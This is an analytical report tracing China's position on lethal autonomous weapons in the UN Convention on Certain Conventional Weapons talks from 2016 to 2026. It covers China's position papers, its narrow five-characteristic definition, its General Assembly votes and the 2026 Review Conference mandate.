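# China's position on lethal autonomous weapons in the UN weapons talks, 2016 to 2026

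## The UN weapons talks and China's 2016 call for a treaty

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are roughly defined as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention in *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), a note by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but have never agreed on a definition. In December 2016 China became the first permanent member of the Security Council to argue in these talks for new international law on such weapons, and in 2018 it called for a ban. But China defines the weapons so narrowly that its ban would leave most autonomous weapons lawful.

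An online post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes researchers who concluded that China's definition of autonomous weapons sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation. The Chinese delegates they interviewed disagreed, because they expected weapons with no human oversight at all to arrive soon, especially in countries as advanced as the United States.

### How the CCW makes law

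The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text contains little more than rules of operation, such as how a state joins and how the parties add to the treaty. The bans and limits are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins must accept at least two of the five, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Many states have not accepted them all; by July 2023, 126 had joined the convention but only 109 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers, according to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. Any party may propose a new protocol, and every five years or so a Review Conference decides what the parties will work on next.

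The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In January 1995, when experts were preparing the protocol on blinding lasers, the United States was the only delegation to oppose any such protocol. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, an insider's account, ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) explains that a few unwilling states could have stopped the protocol, and that the ICRC therefore lobbied governments hard. The United States changed its policy three weeks before the conference opened.

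States can also veto matters much smaller than a treaty. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted the role of observers, so the whole meeting had to be held informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

States that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate elsewhere. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, recalls that Canada did so after the CCW produced only a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, and that Norway did the same for cluster munitions ten years later. Each effort ended in a treaty banning the weapon, but states that object to such treaties stay outside them. A CCW protocol on LAWS would require Russia and the United States at least not to object, and China has wanted to keep the discussion in the CCW.

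### From informal meetings to a group of experts

The CCW took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, after Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended an immediate moratorium on developing them. In response, the CCW's parties scheduled an informal meeting of experts for the following year. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists three of these meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Participants could discuss the subject but not negotiate.

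Most of the states that addressed the point in April 2016 agreed that LAWS did not yet exist, partly because they had chosen to exclude existing weapons that could select and attack targets once someone had switched them on. These included missile defences, some sentry guns and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Davis, Boulanin and colleagues note in *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, a review for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the talks had set these systems aside to concentrate on more futuristic ones. China was not the first to discuss autonomous weapons as something that lay in the future.

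China had so far said little about its own views. Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban, recorded that the Chinese delegation spent much of the April 2016 meeting reacting to other states without stating a position. In private, delegates were arguing over whether to replace the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW's usual body for serious preparatory work. China and Russia had the strongest doubts about this change, according to Davis and colleagues.

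By the preparatory meeting that began on 31 August, China had come to support a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Roele (2016), in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, lists China among some thirty supporters, while the United States and Russia still thought the step premature. The format may have been one attraction for China. All CCW parties belong to a GGE, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend, as UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* explains. The UN would also translate the group's key documents, which makes it easier for poorer countries to take part. Wareham notes that China had asked for such broad participation.

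### What the blinding lasers protocol forbids

When China did state a position, it cited the CCW's 1995 Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, as a model. Campaigners like this precedent too, because the protocol outlawed a weapon before any army had used it in battle, though its text covers less than its reputation suggests.

Article 1 forbids parties to use laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions, or to transfer such weapons to anyone. It does not mention developing, producing or stockpiling them. The negotiators knowingly left out production. Doswald-Beck reports that ten states wanted to ban it and four spoke against, arguing that a production ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate the matter. Article 3 exempts blinding that happens incidentally during the legitimate use of other lasers, including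 those aimed at optical equipment.

Until the conference opened, nobody knew whether China would support the protocol. That spring the Chinese arms company Norinco had been marketing a "Portable Laser Disturber", with a leaflet that advertised its power to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. Once the talks began, China negotiated seriously. It opposed a German draft as too lax because the draft banned only *ordering* troops to blind people, which would not cover a soldier who did it on his own initiative. Afterwards China welcomed the result, and Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had taken its laser off the market. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates, quotes China's praise for the first prohibition of an inhumane weapon "before it had actually been used".

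Twenty years later, in December 2015, the Chinese military's newspaper *PLA Daily* reported that China had been updating its home-made blinding laser weapons. Article 1 of the protocol prohibits firing such weapons at people's eyes or exporting them, but not building or keeping them. The claim in the title of the technology site Futurism's article on the report, *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement*, is therefore wrong, or at least premature. A year after the report, the CCW's parties noted that there had been no confirmed use of blinding lasers anywhere.

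A LAWS protocol modelled on the one for blinding lasers would let a state design, test and store autonomous weapons, provided that it did not use or transfer them. In practice, a government may choose to give up more than such a protocol requires, as the US did with blinding lasers. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, just as the laser protocol was being settled, because the Pentagon wanted to lead by renouncing both the development and the use of lasers meant to blind.

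### The position paper of December 2016

China published its views in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), dated 12 December, the day the CCW's Fifth Review Conference opened. It is a short document in four parts.

China wanted states to define lethal autonomous weapons first, as the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. They would have to settle how many levels of autonomy there are and how to tell them apart, where automation ends and autonomy begins, how both differ from remote control, and what role the human plays. China also wanted them to separate offensive from defensive uses, and lethal from non-lethal ones. Under the consensus rule, any party can keep any item on this long list open. China has not moved from the principle since. In a 2022 working paper, it still called the definition the key to negotiating any practical control measure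 (China, 2022).

China insisted on "a strict definition" of the human role and bluntly rejected vague concepts such as "human judgement" or "meaningful human control". "Meaningful human control" was the campaigners' standard, which required a person to control the choice of targets and every individual attack. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" was the American alternative. China thus turned down the leading proposals of both camps. Its objection had merit, since an engineer or a commander could not learn from either phrase how much control is enough. Even Pakistan, the first country to call for a ban, had said in April that "meaningful human control" offered an approach but not an answer.

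The rejection means that states have to agree on which machines count as LAWS before they can write any rule. A rule about human control does not need a definition of autonomy, because it sets out what people must do, whatever machine they are using.

The negotiators of the protocol that China held up as its model defined the forbidden laser by its purpose and its effect on the eye. Nobody proposed a technical description, and the ICRC thought that attempting one would cause considerable delay. The main committee had set aside four half-day sessions to finish the text. The comparison shows that a CCW protocol can do without the kind of definition China was asking for. It does not prove that China's demand was a delaying tactic, because autonomy is harder to define than blindness, for which doctors have a scale.

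The second part of the paper covers international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Its rule of *distinction* requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at military targets. Its rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. China accepted that this law governs LAWS in principle but doubted that the weapons could follow it. It called their ability to distinguish "doubtful", described them as "incapable of proportionate decisions", and said it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for their use. China gave no reasons, but the Human Rights Watch memorandum, written the year before, had argued that fighters often blend in with civilians, that a machine would struggle to read human behaviour, and that weighing civilian lives against military gain takes human judgement.

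The paper is not quite consistent on distinction. China called the capacity for it doubtful, then wrote flatly a few lines later that such systems "cannot effectively distinguish between soldiers and civilians". It warned that LAWS would lower the cost of war and make wars more frequent. But it also described them as especially suited to dangerous missions involving nuclear, biological or chemical threats, which suggests that it saw some use for them.

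China then dismissed the remedy preferred by France, Britain and the United States, which wanted the CCW to concentrate on sharing good practice in weapons reviews. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews, in which states check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. China accepted that reviews had a positive role but found them inadequate because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. The argument is sound, and it was convenient for governments with different aims. At the preparatory meeting, Pakistan, which wanted a ban, and Russia, which wanted no new law, had both objected to the prominence of weapons reviews in the draft declaration, and China had agreed that the draft need not stress them so much.

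These doubts led China to back a binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS", modelled on the ban on blinding lasers, to close what it saw as a gap in the law. Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that China had never before said in Geneva that it saw a need for a new instrument. *Moving forward in 2016*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' review of the year, welcomed the change, but the Campaign did not count China among the 19 states that by then backed a ban. That was fair, because a protocol on "issues related to the use" of a weapon might prohibit its use or only set conditions for it, and in either case would not cover development and production.

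China called on states to exercise caution in using LAWS until they found a solution, and above all not to use them indiscriminately against civilians. This interim request was not binding, and the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Unlike Heyns, who had asked for a moratorium on development, China did not ask for anything that would slow a weapons programme.

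The protocol is the only part of the paper that would restrict weapons, and it would restrict their use. China's demand for a definition and its closing request for more expert meetings both postpone that protocol. The legal doubts are a reason to act, but China gave no timetable. Russia was using the missing definition as a reason not to set up a GGE at all, whereas China was willing to work on a definition with other states.

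Russia dropped its objection, and the parties created the GGE on 16 December, as the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records. They gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017, but it met for only five. Its task was to explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options", and its topics included the characteristics of LAWS and a working definition. China's next paper for the group came in April 2018, and the analyst Elsa Kania noted in Lawfare that it no longer included support for a binding protocol.

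## What China proposed to ban in 2018 and 2022

China's 2018 position paper and its call for a ban both came at a week-long GGE meeting in Geneva that April. The paper, which Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen date to 11 April in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, listed five characteristics for recognising a lethal autonomous weapon. On 13 April, the last day of the meeting, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", according to Kania's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

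### Did China drop the protocol?

Kania notes that in the new paper China no longer backed a binding protocol and asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". Other scholars do not describe such a retreat. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) write in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* that China has repeatedly supported a legal ban. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who say that in 2018 China was "continuing to endorse" a binding instrument.

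Both accounts can be right. Kania's remark is about one document, while the others describe China's actions over a longer period, including the statement of 13 April, which Kania also reports. So China left a protocol out of its paper and then called for one at most a few days later.

The timetable may partly explain the omission. According to Wareham, the group discussed the characteristics of LAWS on the Monday and Tuesday and reached the "way ahead" only on the Friday. China may have saved its treaty proposal for the Friday session, when treaties were to be discussed. But its paper did touch on the law, and China could easily have repeated its sentence from 2016 there.

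The statement went further than the 2016 paper in one respect, because China was now plainly asking for a ban. But the ban was on "fully autonomous" weapons, a term China had just defined narrowly. Boulanin and colleagues read the two documents together and take the proposed ban to cover only weapons with all five characteristics.

### A ban on use only

When campaigners asked the Chinese delegation what it wanted to ban, China confirmed that its call was "limited to use only", as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) told the meeting the same day. Wareham later reported more explicitly that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them.

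The Campaign nevertheless added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew that week from 22 to 26. This was a generous reading of China's position, because the Campaign itself wanted to prohibit every weapon that lacks meaningful human control and urged governments to outlaw development and production as well as use.

Under a ban on use alone, a state could still build and stockpile fully autonomous weapons. A government with such a stockpile could quickly abandon the ban, which would give its rivals a reason to build stockpiles too. The proposed ban would not have prohibited the Chinese air force's contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania notes that the air force released details of the contest on the day of the Chinese statement.

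There are reasonable arguments for banning only the use of these weapons. Much of the technology is also civilian, and in its paper China warned against any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology". The Campaign answered that states could leave civilian machines alone if they defined the forbidden weapons by the functions of selecting and engaging targets, since a delivery drone does neither. The problem of verification is harder to answer. The same armed drone may need an operator's approval in one software mode and not in another, and an inspector examining it in a hangar could not tell which mode its owner intended to use. A ban on production would therefore be difficult to police, though a ban on use has a similar problem once the drone is in the air.

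China followed the blinding lasers protocol in leaving out development and production. Its proposal may have been narrower on exports, because the protocol also bans transfers, while a ban on "use only", taken literally, would let a state sell fully autonomous weapons abroad. Neither the Campaign's statement nor Wareham's report mentions transfers, and China may not have meant to leave them out.

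### The five characteristics

Lethality, the first characteristic, means that the weapon carries enough payload, such as an explosive charge, to kill. Nearly every armed system meets this test, so it mainly excludes unarmed machines such as reconnaissance drones. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) objects that lethality generally depends on how people use a thing, as with a household hammer, and that "designed to be lethal" is more accurate. China's reference to payload partly meets this objection, because an engineer can measure a charge. According to the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018), some delegations in Geneva thought lethality was essential because the word is in the group's mandate, while others wanted to examine it further.

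The autonomy criterion makes the definition much narrower, because China described autonomy as the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a ...". If a pilot steers a drone to the battlefield and the drone then chooses whom to attack, the drone does not count as autonomous because a human controlled part of the task, even though the machine made the most important decision. With this problem in mind, several delegations pointed out that a semi-autonomous machine can be highly autonomous in its critical functions, while a highly autonomous machine may have no autonomy in those functions.

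China did not say when a task begins. If it begins with the commander's order, no weapon could meet the test. In 2022 China referred to missions "assigned by human beings", which suggests that giving the order does not count as intervention.

The third characteristic is that "once started there is no way to terminate the device", so any off switch would take a weapon outside the definition. Kania points out that a failsafe against malfunctions would be enough to do this, and it is hard to see why an army would buy a weapon without one. China's wording leaves unclear whether a weapon has this characteristic if it has an off switch but an enemy jams the radio link, or the operator has only two seconds to press it. It is also unclear whether a munition that destroys itself after an hour would count. Delegations to the GGE discussed whether weapons with a manual override or a self-destruct function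 belonged in the talks.

China defined a weapon's effect as indiscriminate if it will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". In 2016 China had warned that LAWS could not tell soldiers from civilians, and it now made that inability part of the definition. A weapon that can tell them apart, perhaps even poorly, is therefore not a LAWS. One delegation told the meeting about an underwater vessel, still in development, that would compare sonar readings with a register of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian ship. Under China's definition this vessel would not be a LAWS, no matter how little its owners supervised it.

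The law of armed conflict already forbids attacks that strike regardless of target, so a ban with this condition would add little to states' existing duties. The condition is also hard to reconcile with China's interim request, repeated in the 2018 paper, that states refrain from "any indiscriminate use against civilians". Under China's definition, any use of a LAWS where civilians are present would be indiscriminate.

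Evolution, finally, means that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations". A weapon whose makers train it beforehand and then fix its software does not meet this definition, however sophisticated it is. *China's position on autonomous weapons* raises the question of whether AI agents count as evolving if they store notes in an external memory or pick up a new task from a few examples, since their behaviour can change while the underlying model stays the same. The answer is unclear, as is whose expectations the device has to exceed. China seems to have recognised the difficulty, because in 2022 it encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

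The GGE did not adopt the list. Delegations felt they could leave three of China's five tests (lethality, the "stop button" and the role of self-learning) for later discussion. The chair's summary also records a view that purely technical criteria were not enough to characterise these weapons, because the technology was changing so fast.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has used a much wider concept for its own purposes. Kania cites a 2011 PLA dictionary that defines an artificial intelligence (AI) weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Under a strict reading, no weapon can meet both this definition and the definition of a LAWS that China gave in Geneva, because a weapon that distinguishes enemy targets cannot also kill regardless of target.

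### Four weapons under the five tests

Four examples help show how the tests work together. The first is a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars and that its operator can call off at any moment. The second is identical except that nobody can call it off. The third is a swarm of armed drones that share out targets among themselves and attack every vehicle in an area. Nobody can call off the swarm, and its software does not change after launch. The fourth is a simple landmine that explodes when someone steps on it.

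*Author's illustration: how four weapons fare under China's five characteristics*

| Weapon | Lethal | Fully autonomous | Impossible to terminate | Indiscriminate | Evolves | All five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition, recallable | Yes | No, if supervision counts as control | No | No | No | No |
| Loitering munition, not recallable | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No | No | No |
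| Drone swarm with fixed software | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Landmine | Yes | Yes, unless a fuse is merely automatic | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Removing the recall command changes two of the answers for the loitering munition but not the result. The swarm would kill anyone driving through the area, including ambulance crews, and it falls outside the ban only because its software is fixed. To be banned, it would also have to learn in the field in ways its makers had not foreseen.

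A landmine meets the same criteria as the swarm. China could fairly reply that a pressure fuse is automatic rather than autonomous, a distinction it has wanted states to draw since 2016, and that other treaties deal with mines. The comparison is still useful because mines have killed civilians for generations without being able to learn. Evolution makes a weapon less predictable, but a weapon can be indiscriminate without it.

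### Unacceptable and acceptable systems

In 2018 the five characteristics defined LAWS as a whole. In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, dated 9 August 2022, China wanted the talks to focus on a far larger group, "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". It suggested dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable systems, which states would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. The five characteristics reappear in the paper almost word for word, but they define only the unacceptable systems.

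The 2022 scheme was a concession because it left room to regulate a weapon that lacked one of the characteristics in the 2018 definition. Under that definition, such a weapon was not a LAWS, and the GGE would have had no reason to discuss it.

Acceptable systems may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they are "always under human control". China had rejected "meaningful human control" in 2016 as too vague, and "human control" is no clearer. But this time China added a practical standard. People must be able to suspend the weapon at any time, and it must comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, the last of which requires an attacker to take care to spare civilians. Gerald Mako observes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that this is closer to supervision "on the loop", where a person watches and can step in,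 than to a rule that a person must approve every attack.

If the ban covers only systems with all five of the characteristics that China listed for unacceptable systems, some weapons are neither banned nor acceptable. The loitering munition that nobody can recall is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. But it does not have all five characteristics either, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. The same is true of the swarm and, if it counts as autonomous, the landmine.

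China's wording leaves some room to close this gap. It wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five, and in the next paragraph proposed a legal instrument against systems "with all of the five characteristics". A government that wanted a wide ban might cite the first phrase to argue that some other feature could make a weapon unacceptable. But the phrase could just as easily narrow the ban, because if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, each addition makes the ban cover less.

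Mako interprets China's threshold as requiring all five characteristics, and finds that China kept this threshold in its contributions up to the GGE's 2025 sessions. This interpretation is the more natural one, because China proposed a treaty only for weapons with all five and warned in the same paper that "general prohibitions or restrictions" might undermine countries' legitimate defence. But China wrote only that weapons with all five "clearly" carry grave humanitarian risks. It did not rule out prohibiting weapons with three or four, and a negotiator could press China on this.

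Even for the worst weapons, China's language was more tentative in 2022 than in 2016. In 2016 China had said that it "supports" a legally binding protocol. In 2022 it wrote that the international community "could consider" following the example of the blinding lasers protocol and "work to reach a legal instrument". The instrument would prohibit the weapons themselves, with no mention of limiting the ban to their use, which may go further than China's 2018 statement. On research and development, however, China asked countries only to "enhance self-restraint".

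China also asked the GGE to distinguish offensive from defensive autonomous weapons, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. It said this would make the discussion more accurate, especially for developing countries, and did not propose different rules for each kind. But either distinction could later be used to justify an exemption.

China supported "tiered and categorized regulation" of acceptable systems but left each country to choose its own measures and how to carry them out. States would share experience through case studies and workshops, train the people who develop and use the weapons, and perhaps agree on ethical norms. In 2016 China had called national weapons reviews inadequate. Its 2022 paper does not mention them, but China was now proposing to govern most autonomous weapons by national measures that would vary between states just as the reviews do. As a party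 to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, China has to review its own new weapons anyway. Mako notes that it discloses very little about how it does so, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a Chinese weapon counts as acceptable.

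## China's conditions for a treaty and its votes, 2021 to 2026

### From one weapon to all military AI

Between its 2018 and 2022 papers on LAWS, China wrote a position paper on regulating the military use of artificial intelligence in general. Li Song, its ambassador for disarmament, gave it to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Zhao (2021), in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*, a report for the state-run *China Daily*, describes the paper as China's first on the subject and the first of its kind under the CCW.

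The paper covers the research, development, deployment and use of military applications of AI, many of which involve no autonomous weapon. An army can use AI to sort satellite images, for instance, or to suggest targets to an officer who makes every decision to fire. Neither application could have the five characteristics that China requires of a LAWS.

China's reasons for wanting rules had widened too. In 2016 it mostly doubted that machines could obey the law of armed conflict. In 2021 it listed humanitarian concerns last, after mutual trust, global strategic stability and preventing an arms race. Li said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

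That warning would be hard to turn into a rule because it concerns a government's reasons for acquiring weapons. Every army that buys a better missile seeks some superiority, and nobody has a measure of when superiority becomes absolute. Even a narrow ban on LAWS would at least give lawyers a list of features to check.

Zhao reports no call for a ban on LAWS or anything else. Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesman, explained the initiative by asking countries to develop military AI responsibly, seek consensus on regulation through dialogue, and set up an international system open to all. None of this would require a state to give up any weapons. However, China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" systems eight months later, so it had not given up on a ban.

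Widening the subject beyond LAWS could help control weapons that China's definition of LAWS leaves out, such as a drone swarm with fixed software. But China offered only general principles for this larger field, and the GGE could not have negotiated rules for most of it because its mandate covers only technologies "in the area of" LAWS. China still counted the 2021 paper among its contributions to the GGE in a working paper of November 2025.

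In early 2026 China refused to sign a joint declaration of principles for military AI at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), as did Israel, Russia and the United States, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The summit was held in Spain, outside the UN. China had itself brought the subject of military AI to the CCW, but its refusal does not quite contradict the 2021 paper. China has asked for the UN to be the main channel for arms control, and a government can favour rules without liking a particular text.

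### "When the conditions are mature"

In October 2025 China told the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, that it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first agree on a working characterisation of the weapons and on the scope of the rules (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). China also called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for the subject.

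China's demand for a definition goes back to 2016, when it was a precondition for discussing anything else. By 2025 China had softened the demand. It welcomed the GGE's "substantive discussions and progress" and asked only for a "working" characterisation, which negotiators can use without treating it as the final legal wording. But it now also wanted agreement on scope, meaning which weapons and activities the rules would cover. Scope is normally one of the main issues in treaty negotiations, so China was asking states to settle a good part of the treaty before negotiating it.

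China did not say whether agreement on these two points would be enough, and the English wording allows either reading. If it would be enough, other governments can judge how close the conditions are to being mature. If the two points are only a minimum, China could agree to both and still decide that the conditions are not mature, perhaps because of tensions between the major powers. To test China's commitment, a negotiator could start by asking which reading it meant.

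China's conditions are harder to meet in the CCW because consensus there on characterisation and scope needs Russia's consent. Russia told the First Committee in November 2023 that it opposed any legally binding instrument on LAWS. As long as China insists on both the CCW and prior consensus, Russia can prevent the conditions from being met, whatever China would accept.

China did not mention a binding instrument on LAWS in its November 2025 working paper, which it submitted for the CCW's annual meeting. That meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, so a written paper was the obvious way to put views on record. China (2025) again called the CCW the most appropriate forum and wanted the GGE to continue its discussions under the existing mandate and make substantive progress "as soon as possible". It also made "adhering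 to consensus-building" one of its three proposals for the convention as a whole.

This omission is weak evidence that China was retreating from its support for a treaty. China had endorsed a binding instrument only a month earlier, and the November paper covers the whole convention, including Chinese help with clearing mines in more than 40 countries. Only part of one paragraph deals with LAWS, though it mentions the forum and the mandate but not the treaty.

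### The votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. Its resolutions do not bind states or the CCW, but they show how much support an idea has. Since 2023 the Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about LAWS, first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly.

*First Committee votes on LAWS*

| Year | What the text asked for | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
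|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Not against |
| 2025 | Completion of the GGE's existing work | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument, in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Not against |

The 2023 draft became Resolution 78/241. The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records several delegations' reasons for their votes. Russia voted against the draft because it saw it as an attempt to move the subject out of the GGE, which it called "the only and best forum". Iran abstained, partly because the draft lacked a clear definition of lethal autonomous weapons and referred to human rights. The United States voted in favour, although it thought "the time is not right" to negotiate a binding instrument and opposed any process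 parallel to the CCW.

China's position overlaps with all three explanations. It shares Iran's concern about definitions, and like Russia and the United States it prefers the CCW. The United States voted for the resolution despite preferring the CCW and doubting the timing of a treaty, so neither view required a government to withhold its support. The resolution asked for a report, which a state could support without agreeing to negotiate anything. China's abstention was therefore more cautious than its stated conditions required, though much less hostile than Russia's vote.

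The 2024 resolution went further by opening informal talks in New York, where states outside the CCW could take part. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, welcomed a forum "that cannot be stymied by abuse of consensus". Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the text in committee. China took part in the talks, although it regarded the CCW as the better place for the subject. It was among the first countries to speak when they opened on 12 May 2025, according to the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

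In 2025 the sponsors asked for less, essentially that the GGE finish its existing task, but China still abstained. This abstention is harder to reconcile with China's statements than the one in 2023, because the text supported work in China's preferred forum, where China itself was calling for rapid progress.

On 29 October 2026 the committee made a much stronger request, that the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Five states voted against it: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China was not one of them, so it voted in favour, abstained or did not vote. Even a vote in favour would not have committed China to a treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a political declaration.

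The United States had supported the 2023 resolution but was now voting against. China, which had abstained in 2023, did not join it in voting against.

### The experts' report of September 2026

By the time of that vote, the GGE had partly met China's conditions. Since 2023, its mandate had been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as states commented on it. It agreed on a final report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026.

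In den Bosch presented the results the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, the elements include a characterisation of LAWS, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report also contains restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international law, but that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

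The characterisation matters most for China because agreement on what states were discussing is one of the two things it had said must come before a treaty. States had now reached that agreement by consensus in the CCW, but only provisionally. The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so any party can still argue that neither the characterisation nor the scope is settled.

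China also changed its position on the passage about human control. It rejected such terms as too vague in 2016, but in 2026 it joined a consensus that requires human judgement and control. This does not necessarily mean it dropped its objection to vague terms, because the elements also specify how people are to exercise that control.

China welcomed the report. On the opening day of the preparatory meeting, its delegate favoured "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" and hoped that the parties would agree on a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the United Nations transcript. In the later debate on LAWS, China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW. It also looked forward to a "mutually acceptable" next mandate for the GGE, which the Review Conference should reach through "consensus-based negotiations". China did not ask for treaty negotiations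 in either statement, or mention a protocol or a binding instrument.

Other delegations were more specific. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Sri Lanka asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a binding instrument and said that consensus should not prevent progress. France hoped for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument". Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China's position was closer to Austria's than Russia's was, because China accepted that new technologies call for new rules. But a mandate acceptable to everyone needed Russia's agreement, and China did not say what it would do if Russia refused to negotiate.

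### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the Review Conference's committee on LAWS, circulated a draft mandate for the conference to consider. It called for completing a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the two years. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed a faster timetable, with a draft protocol in 2027. By early September, 70 of the CCW's parties supported moving to negotiations, which Human Rights Watch counts as a majority.

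The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the following days. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". The GGE had worked under that wording since 2023, so the alternative would have left its task much the same.

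On Friday the delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework convention. Supporters of a treaty then gave way on its legal status, and the protocol became first an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they had been removed by half past three.

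The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they have until 2028 to do so. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules could be legally binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably.

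Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the outcome and does not mention China. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result, but in an Associated Press report on ABC News, activists likewise accused only Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Neither account shows that China supported Schialer's protocol. Much of the bargaining was private, and China could have disliked the word "negotiate" but left Russia to object to it.

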